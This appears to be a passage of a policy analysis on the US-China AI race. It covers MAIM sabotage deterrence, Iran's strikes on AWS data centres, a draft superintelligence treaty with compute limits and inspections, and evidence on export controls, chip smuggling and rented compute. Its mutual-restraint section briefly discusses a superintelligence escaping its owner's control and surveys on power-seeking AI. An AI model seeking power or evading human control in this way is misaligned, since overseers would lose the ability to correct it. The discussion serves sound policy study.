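Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence differ, but say that critics are applying the wrong test. Under MAIM, a state strikes first, to stop a project that threatens it, so its weapons do not have to survive a first strike. Sabotage also works whether or not the project's owner knows who did it. And MAIM has to last only some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

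The case for deterrence is right about retaliation but less convincing about whether the victim would know who attacked. Early sabotage is meant to work as a warning, which is useless if the victim doesn't know who sent it or why. Engineers who found an unexplained fault in a training run would probably look for a bug before they suspected Chinese sabotage. To send a clear warning, a state would have to admit the sabotage, and it would then face the retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

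### How likely states are to attack

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says that researchers disagree widely about the chance of a preventive war over AI, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme. Burdette and Demelash think the chance is low in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In their framework, a government weighs how large a shift in power it expects, whether an attack would prevent the shift, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks a conflict is coming anyway.

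Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is a problem for MAIM, which is mainly about the weaker side attacking the leader. If they are right, the state that is catching up may be in more danger than the leader.

Some American advice already leans that way. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, advised Washington to run an exercise on how and when it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), described the report as a proposal for military strikes. Although the report's list of recommendations includes the exercise but not strikes, a Chinese planner who read the database entry could misunderstand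 American policy. Such misunderstandings would be much more dangerous if both countries had adopted MAIM.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent.

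These are personal judgements, but the method shows how quickly a plausible story becomes unlikely when every step has to hold. The method may also understate the effect of the threat, because Delaney's second step requires an attack that causes a delay. That leaves out the case where the threat alone persuades the United States to slow down.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that preventive war is less likely because many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, they might risk a nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They would have less reason to take that risk if, as Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues, the military advantage of getting AGI first is smaller than it seems. Even a perfect intelligence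 would struggle to win easily against a modern army that was adapting to it.

This leaves supporters of MAIM with a dilemma. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't threaten anyone over it, but one that does may attack when it should wait. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees the same difficulty for anyone who briefs politicians about AI.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

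On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

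The drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. AWS divides its UAE operation into three zones so that a fault in one should not stop the others, but the attack disabled two of them. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed, and the outages also affected ride sharing, food delivery and business software.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The military uses Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* (2026), but has not disclosed whether the attack disrupted its work. Iran then threatened data centres throughout the region. Months later, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site, and Iranian state media claimed the missiles had destroyed it.

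The damage lasted much longer than the outages. In September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain operation or the data stored only in one of its UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) also reported that several sites could not be restarted. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

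Most of its customers had resumed work by then, using backups or copies of their data in other regions. Amazon also kept to its plan to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. So a state much weaker than China put commercial data centres out of action for over six months but barely slowed the company that owned them. A very large training run might be harder to move than a bank's records, because few other sites would have enough linked chips.

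The attacks may have done more harm to the Gulf's plans to become a centre for AI. Under a plan dating from May 2025, OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex in the UAE as part of its Stargate programme. By September 2026 it had still not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Iran's regional threat would cover the site, and a tenant would naturally hesitate, but OpenAI had already gone ten months without signing when the first drones arrived.

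The UAE is considering underground data centres. If it can build them at a reasonable cost, Hendrycks and Khoja were too confident that AI projects must stay exposed to attack.

Iran's attacks are good evidence that an enemy can disable a data centre, but they are a weak test of MAIM. Iran was already at war and was punishing a company that worked for its enemy. It did not demand that anyone stop building superintelligence, and it attacked sites in the Gulf that were much easier to reach than those in the United States.

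### Iran's enrichment programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel, because Iran's enemies tried for years to stop it from acquiring a powerful technology. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, as a precedent for sabotage. The worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed.

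Iran replaced the machines within months and went on enriching uranium. Obama administration officials believed the whole sabotage campaign had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter. Iran later had far more centrifuges than before the attack.

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites, and the Pentagon estimated that this delayed Iran's nuclear program by one to two years. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to this kind of preemption. The comparison supports their claim that states will attack a project they fear, but years of sabotage and open threats had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States do, so an attack on either country's AI projects would be much riskier.

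A delay of a year or two might matter more in AI, where a rival could use the time to catch up. But the attacker would probably have to strike again, and each time the target would have had longer to prepare.

The threat of attack may also help persuade a rival to negotiate. In 2015 Iran agreed to take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of use and accept inspections in return for relief from sanctions. It is hard to separate the effect of the threats from that of the sanctions. Iran kept to the main limits for more than three years, longer than any estimate of the delay caused by Stuxnet, and began to break them only after the United States withdrew from the deal.

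## The case for mutual restraint

Some researchers want the United States and China to agree on limits for superintelligence before either builds it, much as Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015. They share many of the fears behind MAIM, but they would rather have each state open its data centres to inspectors than threaten to disable the other's.

The central argument for mutual restraint is that a race would defeat itself, because any superintelligence powerful enough to justify racing for it would also be dangerous enough to make racing irrational. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument most fully. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and work out what else would follow from them, without trying to show that superintelligence is near.

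### Why a race would defeat itself

People who want to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would have to improve suddenly for this to happen, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual improvement. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. The case for racing also assumes that governments understand all this and care most about their own survival.

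On those assumptions, as under MAIM, a rival might attack the project to stop it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might keep its project secret, but it would struggle to hide the data centres, the power use and the researchers. The rival might also hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but the race would then have to be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Better security would not help much either, because a rival that could no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work would have more reason to attack.

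A state that won the race would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's, and a sudden jump in ability would leave very little time to develop new methods of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI, not necessarily superintelligent, would emerge by 2043.

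Even if a state kept control of its AI, the company or agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country that the state had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think an American project could therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

This is a good argument against a crash programme to build superintelligence, but it applies much less to ordinary competition. If AI improves gradually, no state gains a decisive advantage, and more chips than a rival are still useful to have. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could keep a general technological lead without racing for superintelligence. Their argument doesn't settle whether Nvidia should sell H200s to China.

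*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also describes dangers that don't depend on superintelligence. A race would speed up the automation of warfare and give leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe it would win a war.

The same paper casts doubt on whether China is racing to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, but technology companies do much of the lobbying. American officials have also encouraged the idea. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The worry is that Beijing will start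 racing because it thinks Washington already is.

Public statements are weak evidence about what a secretive government is doing. China is also competing hard in chips, but a country can want its own chips without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

### How much trust restraint needs

Many people who favour racing think that it is unavoidable, because each side would race whatever the other did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is really a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, shown here for one of the two states:

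| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their table prints the payoffs for a lone racer and a lone abstainer the other way round, but their explanation requires this version.)

Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that inspections need not be perfect.

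The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to race even if it fully trusted the other. A government that felt sure it could control superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly, so the argument depends on leaders fearing that they could lose control of a superintelligence their own state built.

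A state that fears losing control of a superintelligence may still build one if it worries more that a rival will. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An inspection system that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would lead the United States to hold back, even though the technology would be no safer.

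### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written out what such a system might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and one of them is the David Abecassis who criticised MAIM. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would each have a veto over its decisions. The main limits apply to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

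| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, so the ban would have stopped it.

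Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (half a cabinet in Clancy and Naugle's model) would have to be at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of an operator's declared work. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one.

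Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because someone cheating with that many would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. After four more years at that rate, 16 chips could reach in nine days the level of ability that now takes them two years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. These measures are probably the hardest part for a democracy to accept, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too.

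A state accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The coalition could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the site, and the others would agree not to retaliate. The draft keeps the threat behind MAIM but ties it to written limits, and a count of training operations is a much clearer limit than an "intelligence recursion".

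The rules on surprise inspections have a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the coalition's executive council had agreed unanimously, and those two countries would be the council's first members. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, though, and each country would still have its satellites and spies.

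Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* proposes the easier step of sharing research on keeping AI under control. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so sharing this research makes sense even without inspections.

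### What governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reports that the talks planned for September would be the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the channels announced in May would achieve.

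After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026), but it is about AI in general. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

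Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department filed its rule on foreign data centres. They talked for an hour but did not resolve their dispute over chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

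Bessent described this agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that it should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Without an agreed text, nobody can say which version China accepted.

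On 30 November Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among countries that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

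These announcements carry very different weight:

| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Statements by both governments |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's Foreign Ministry said in September that both sides had agreed to sign it |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account |
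| Manchester Compact | A British proposal |

None of these measures would limit how much compute a country can use or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that suspected sabotage could ask the other side about it before retaliating.

The talks also cast doubt on a central assumption of Katzke and Futerman's argument. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said during the September visit that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. A president who does not fear losing control of superintelligence has much less reason to give up the chance of building it first.

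### Cheating, the American lead and pressure

The most obvious objection is that a state could cheat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups below 100 to be very hard to find. A state that shows inspectors enough to prove its honesty may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy.

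That seems too optimistic, because companies can train new models on the same chips that serve their customers. It is even harder to check whether a finished model is helping to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to such work. A year later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described coding agents as already playing a crucial part in AI engineering. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would probably have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which means much more intrusive inspections.

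Supporters reply that a cheating state would have to fool satellites, inspectors and its own employees all at once. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The supporters' argument is convincing for a project that needs thousands of people and tens of thousands of chips, but less so if better methods let a small team do the same work.

Another objection is that the United States would give up more than China. It has about seven times as much compute, but under a common limit it could not use the extra compute to train better models. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead. The plan would also end much of the policy of denial, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another, though Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chip-making machines.

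Leading powers have accepted such losses before. Under a 1922 treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits that removed more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But the two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces, so neither gave up a sevenfold lead.

Supporters of restraint would say that a lead in a race to superintelligence is worthless if the race ends in war or loss of control. Under mutual restraint, the United States could also keep using its larger stock of chips to run existing models. But American companies would certainly lose the income they expected from better models, to avoid a disaster that might not have happened.

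Finally, pressure may bring a rival to talks. Americans could argue that chip controls made China willing to negotiate. But in July 2026, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries (Asia Times, 2026). The order of events doesn't show who is right. The United States had been restricting chip sales for almost four years by then, so the controls don't explain the timing very well.

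Pressure can persuade a rival to attend a meeting, but in a trust dilemma the rival will hold back only if it expects the other side to do the same. The November chip rule didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump, but it gave him little reason to expect American restraint. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Bessent didn't suggest such an exchange after Shenzhen, and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

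## Does denial reduce a rival's computing power and model quality?

Bessent's case for keeping the American lead assumes that export controls help to preserve it. They can do so only if they reduce the number of chips that suppliers ship to China and this leaves Chinese companies with fewer chips, less compute and worse models. The effect can weaken at any step, because smugglers can replace lost shipments, companies can rent machines abroad, and developers can use better methods to produce a good model on fewer chips. There is good evidence that China is short of compute and that the controls are a large part of the reason, but much weaker evidence that they have held back its models.

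### What happened to exports

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) studies monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore from January 2017 to August 2024. The data cover 32 product groups: 13 of chips, 17 of chip-making equipment and 2 of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips. New American controls on sales to China took effect four times during this period, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

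Chip sales rise and fall for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading. Bonnet and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. They compared sales of restricted products to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales of unrestricted products to China.

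Suppose American sales of a restricted chip fall by 28 per cent in China and by 10 per cent elsewhere. Sales to China are then 0.72/0.9, or 80 per cent, of what they would have been had they fallen only as much as elsewhere. If sales of unrestricted products changed by the same percentage in China as elsewhere, the method would attribute a 20 per cent fall to the controls.

The actual estimates differ sharply between chips and equipment:

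| Exporter | Chips sold to China | Equipment sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −21% | No significant change |
| All other exporters together | No significant change | +66.2% |
| European Union | – | +139% |
| Singapore | +36.7% | +94% |
| Japan | – | +65% |
| Taiwan | −25.8% | −37.7% |

The fall in American chip exports is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range from a 39 per cent fall to no change. A second estimate, which leaves out months with no sales, shows a fall of 36 per cent.

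Neither number measures the loss of AI chips. Customs categories are broad, so an H100 can be counted with cheap processors that need no licence. If banned chips made up a fifth of sales in a category, a ban that worked perfectly would reduce the category's total by only a fifth. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so many of them never pass through American customs. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports is probably better evidence that Washington can restrict AI chips made abroad. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ando and others, which found that Japan sold China far fewer high-end chips after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List.

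Other countries sold about $11.45 billion more equipment a year. Chinese factories that could not buy ASML's best machines reportedly bought more of its older ones. They also bought early because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls, as both did in 2023. Some of the increase was therefore stockpiling, which would reduce later purchases.

China was also subsidising new chip factories at the time. If those factories needed the machines that Washington restricted, the method would wrongly count some of their purchases as an effect of the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed more strictly for changes in Chinese demand, the increase shrank from 66 to about 37 per cent, which is still large. China may eventually use the machines to regain some of the compute it lost to the chip controls.

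### What happened to listed firms

Bonnet and colleagues left out the Entity List because it restricts sales to named organisations. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied what happens to a firm after the Commerce Department lists it. They identified 1,227 listed firms in China, but only 149 had enough financial data. They compared these 149 with firms that the department listed later or not at all, and gave more weight to those that had resembled the listed firms before the listing.

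Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent and employment by 33 per cent on average. Total assets fell by 36 per cent, as firms ran down their cash and lost intangible assets, which can include licences to use American technology. The revenue loss grew from 35 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five, although only firms listed before 2020 had five years of data after listing.

The firms did not become significantly less solvent, so Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes firms smaller but doesn't usually put them out of business. The evidence about survival is weak, because they included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which would leave out a firm that collapsed in its second year.

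Losses at listed firms may also overstate China's loss. Albertson and colleagues couldn't see whether firms moved their business to new companies with other names, which would make the old firm shrink while its owners carried on as before. Customers may also have switched to Chinese competitors. The firms averaged only about 640 employees before listing, so they are a poor guide to Huawei, which the United States listed in 2019. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times report that Huawei is now central to China's AI push.

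### How many chips China has

China publishes no count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from sales, trade records and satellite images. They usually convert the result into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, even though its fast memory makes it good at running models. The unit therefore understates how useful some of China's chips are.

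In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, made an unusually detailed estimate of one site's power capacity. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and worked out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades suggested that some of the buildings were already running, though one apparently was not.

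Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside Horinger, assuming that each was installed four months after it was sold. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with a range of about 3 to 12 per cent.

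Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison matters for training because the largest runs need many chips close together. But it is a poor guide to a country's total compute, since a country could have plenty spread over many smaller sites.

Huawei's total output is also small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate it at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. The figure Feith cited was lower, at 1 to 2 per cent of American capacity. Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026.

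*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home. This is good evidence of a shortage, but the United States did not cause all of it. By early November, China's own import limits were keeping about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

Chinese chips now have more than half of their home market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). That share can rise even if China has not replaced the chips it lost. Suppose Nvidia's sales in China fall from 80 units to 20 while Chinese makers' sales rise from 20 to 25. The Chinese share rises from 20 to 56 per cent, but the country gets fewer than half as many chips as before.

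### Smuggled chips

Smugglers try not to leave records, so estimates of what they carry depend on indirect evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have good reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide its origin from Chinese ones. Customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

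The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips at the average price that one large buyer, Megaspeed, paid for Nvidia chips and their servers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in the same two years. The two numbers are compatible because Malaysia is only one route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

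Megaspeed's case shows how hard it is to tell smuggling from legal rental. The company is nominally Singaporean and rents Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

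Power requirements can also reveal smuggling. Grunewald describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it seems unlikely that all of the servers stayed in the country.

By comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China legally since Washington began allowing those sales in December 2025. If Tavenner's figure is right, smugglers delivered more than ten times as many chips in two years as licensed exporters did in the following eleven months.

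### Compute that Chinese companies can use

Chinese companies also train models on chips rented abroad. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, reported a South China Morning Post forecast that Chinese companies would have access to rented foreign compute equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These rentals were mostly legal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a US agency was still working out how the rentals operated.

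The main estimates measure different things:

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips | About 750,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's ownership data |
| Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 | 907,000 chips, or about 690,000 H100-equivalents | Sales estimates that Cottier and Bye cite |
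| Licensed H200s delivered to mainland China by November 2026 | About 40,000 chips | Grunewald's estimate |
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips | An estimate that Tavenner cites |
| Compute rented abroad in 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents | Forecast that ServerNews reports |

These figures are hard to reconcile. The 910Cs alone come close to the total for all the chips that Chinese companies owned three months earlier, yet that total should also include the Nvidia chips they had bought legally. Either one of the estimates is wrong, or many of the 910Cs were sold in early 2026 or had not yet been installed in a data centre.

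Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the average smuggled chip is about as powerful as an H100, smuggled and rented chips add up to about 1.45 million H100-equivalents, and China's total would be around 3 million. Chinese companies would then have roughly doubled the compute they legally own since the end of 2025, which is plausible given how fast Huawei has been selling chips.

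Estimates of the American lead vary for similar reasons. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for chips by location. Parrack (2026) estimates nine times as much in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Counting only the compute that Chinese companies own raises the ratio to 14.

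Counting rented machines as China's cuts the American lead considerably. Epoch AI's figures by location put about 10.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and about 1.5 million in China. Adding another million in rented compute to China's total would lower the ratio from about 7 to a little over 4. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the American total dates from late 2025 and has grown since. Even so, renting seems to have undone much of what the controls achieved.

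The November 2026 rule could reverse this if officials enforce it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) judges a policy between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing more likely than either, so Chinese companies may keep some of their rented compute.

Chinese chips are also hard to use, so their rated speed overstates how useful they are. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so developers pay more to train on them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. This is some of the most direct evidence that a shortage of Nvidia chips slows Chinese laboratories, although it comes from one company.

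Running a finished model is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and are starting to train some. Li finds that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models mostly on Nvidia chips.

Denial does even less to limit how many people abroad use those models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

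### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese models in months. If an American model reaches a certain score in January and a Chinese one first matches it in August, the gap is seven months. Wildeford and Delaney put the gap at about six months in 2025. Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November 2026. Later that month, Parekh described a lead that had grown to nine months, from between three and six.

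Other researchers think there is hardly any gap left between American and Chinese models. A Stanford University study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The measured gap depends partly on how hard the test is, because an easy test can't separate models that get almost everything right. In a simulated cyberattack in July 2026, the leading American models got much further than China's Kimi K3.

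A gap in months does not translate simply into compute. Suppose the United States has *R* times as much compute as China, and compute grows by a factor of *g* a year in both countries. Suppose also that better methods, which both sides learn, multiply what a chip can achieve by *e* a year. If the quality of a model depends only on compute and methods, China will be behind by

ln *R* / ln (*g* × *e*) years.

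Compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, which makes *e* equal to 3. The last column shows what would happen if methods improved much faster:

| American lead in compute | Gap if methods improve 3-fold a year | Gap if methods improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
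| 7 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 14 times | 16 months | 10 months |

This rough calculation shows why the gap is a poor measure of how well the controls work. With a sevenfold lead in compute, faster progress in methods would shrink the gap from 12 months to 7 even if the controls kept out as many chips as before. Journalists might take the smaller gap as evidence that the controls were failing, even though China's share of the world's compute had not changed.

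The calculation also suggests that Chinese models are better than expected from China's own compute. A gap of six to nine months corresponds to an American compute lead of only about 2.7 to 4.5 times. Rented machines could explain much of the difference, since counting them reduces the lead to a little over 4 times. Chinese laboratories might also devote a larger share of their chips to their best models, or have developed better methods.

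Distillation could also partly explain why Chinese models stay several months behind American ones despite being trained on far fewer chips. A laboratory can use it to get close to an American model, but can't overtake that model by copying alone, because it has nothing better to copy. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on copying and American companies block it, the gap would widen even with no change in the chip controls.

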